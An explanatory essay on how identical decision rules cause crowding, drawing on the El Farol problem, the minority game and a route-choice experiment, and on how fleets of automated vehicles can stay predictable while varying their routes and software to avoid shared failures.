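Crowding can make a good choice bad even when nothing has malfunctioned. The economist Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people each decide whether to go on a Thursday night, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. If everyone uses the same method to predict attendance, all 100 go when they expect a quiet night and all stay at home when they expect a crowd, so the prediction is wrong either way.

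Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game in 1997. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. With 101 players, the number of winners depends on how they choose:

| How the players choose | Average number of winners |
|---|---|
| All use the same rule | 0 |
| Each tosses a coin | About 46 |
| 50 always choose one side, 51 the other | 50 |

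The fixed arrangement is the most predictable of these and also produces the most winners. Nobody can gain by switching sides, because a player who leaves the larger side makes the other side the larger one. The same 51 people always lose, but the players could fix this by taking turns according to a published list.

Traffic advice has the same structure, since advice based on correct data can become wrong when every driver follows it. Suppose 1,000 cars can take road A, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars, or road B, which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. If 750 take A and 250 take B, both roads take 25 minutes. Now suppose an app advises every driver to take whichever road was faster yesterday, and they all do. When they all take A, the trip takes 30 minutes. The empty road B looks faster, so the next day they all take B, and the trip takes 40 minutes.

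Real groups do better because people respond differently to the same news. In *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour* (Selten et al., 2007), groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. Travel times would be equal with 12 people on the main road and six on the side road. The average numbers came very close to that split, but the numbers fluctuated until the end. Telling people the travel times on both roads, rather than only their own, made the fluctuations slightly smaller, so information need not cause crowding. People who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

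### Predictable without being identical

To a pedestrian, a car is predictable if it stops at red lights and signals before turning. The pedestrian doesn't need every car to run the same code or take the same road, so developers can vary both.

Visible roles let agents behave differently without surprising others, as when teammates search different rooms. In the two-road example, the traffic authority could use number plates to send three in four cars to road A. Nobody would gain by disobeying, since both roads take 25 minutes. But a visible role can invite exploitation if it reveals that the agent always gives way. A light showing what a car is about to do is safer in this respect than a sign marking it as automated.

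Running different software on vehicles that follow the same road rules can limit shared failures. Suppose the city's 1,000 vehicles run four separately written programs, 250 on each, and each program has a 1% chance of failing each day. The average number stopped is still ten a day. The chance that some vehicles stop rises from 1% to about 4%, but more than 250 stop on only about one day in 1,700, and all 1,000 almost never stop at once.

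This calculation optimistically assumes that the programs fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Programmers find the same cases hard, and fleets may share map suppliers, mobile networks and training data. Separate programs must also be tested together, or they may interpret an unmarked junction differently and cause the standoffs that common rules prevent.

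Cheaper measures deal with particular causes. An operator can install an update on 50 vehicles before the other 950, so that a bad update stops only those 50. Vehicles also need to be able to get out of the way without help when connections are lost or remote workers are overloaded. According to the Chinese column on Wuhan, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 requires automated vehicles to control themselves safely when communications or remote assistance fail.

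Randomness is useful where nobody's safety depends on predicting the choice. If each of the 1,000 drivers independently takes road A with probability 0.75, the number on it typically varies by about 14 cars, which changes the trip time by less than 20 seconds. That is almost as good as assigning roads by number plate, and no driver has to know what the others chose. A police patrol can likewise choose its route at random so that an attacker can't tell which street it will visit next. Its driver still stops at red lights and indicates before every turn, so a cyclist beside the car knows which way it is about to turn.
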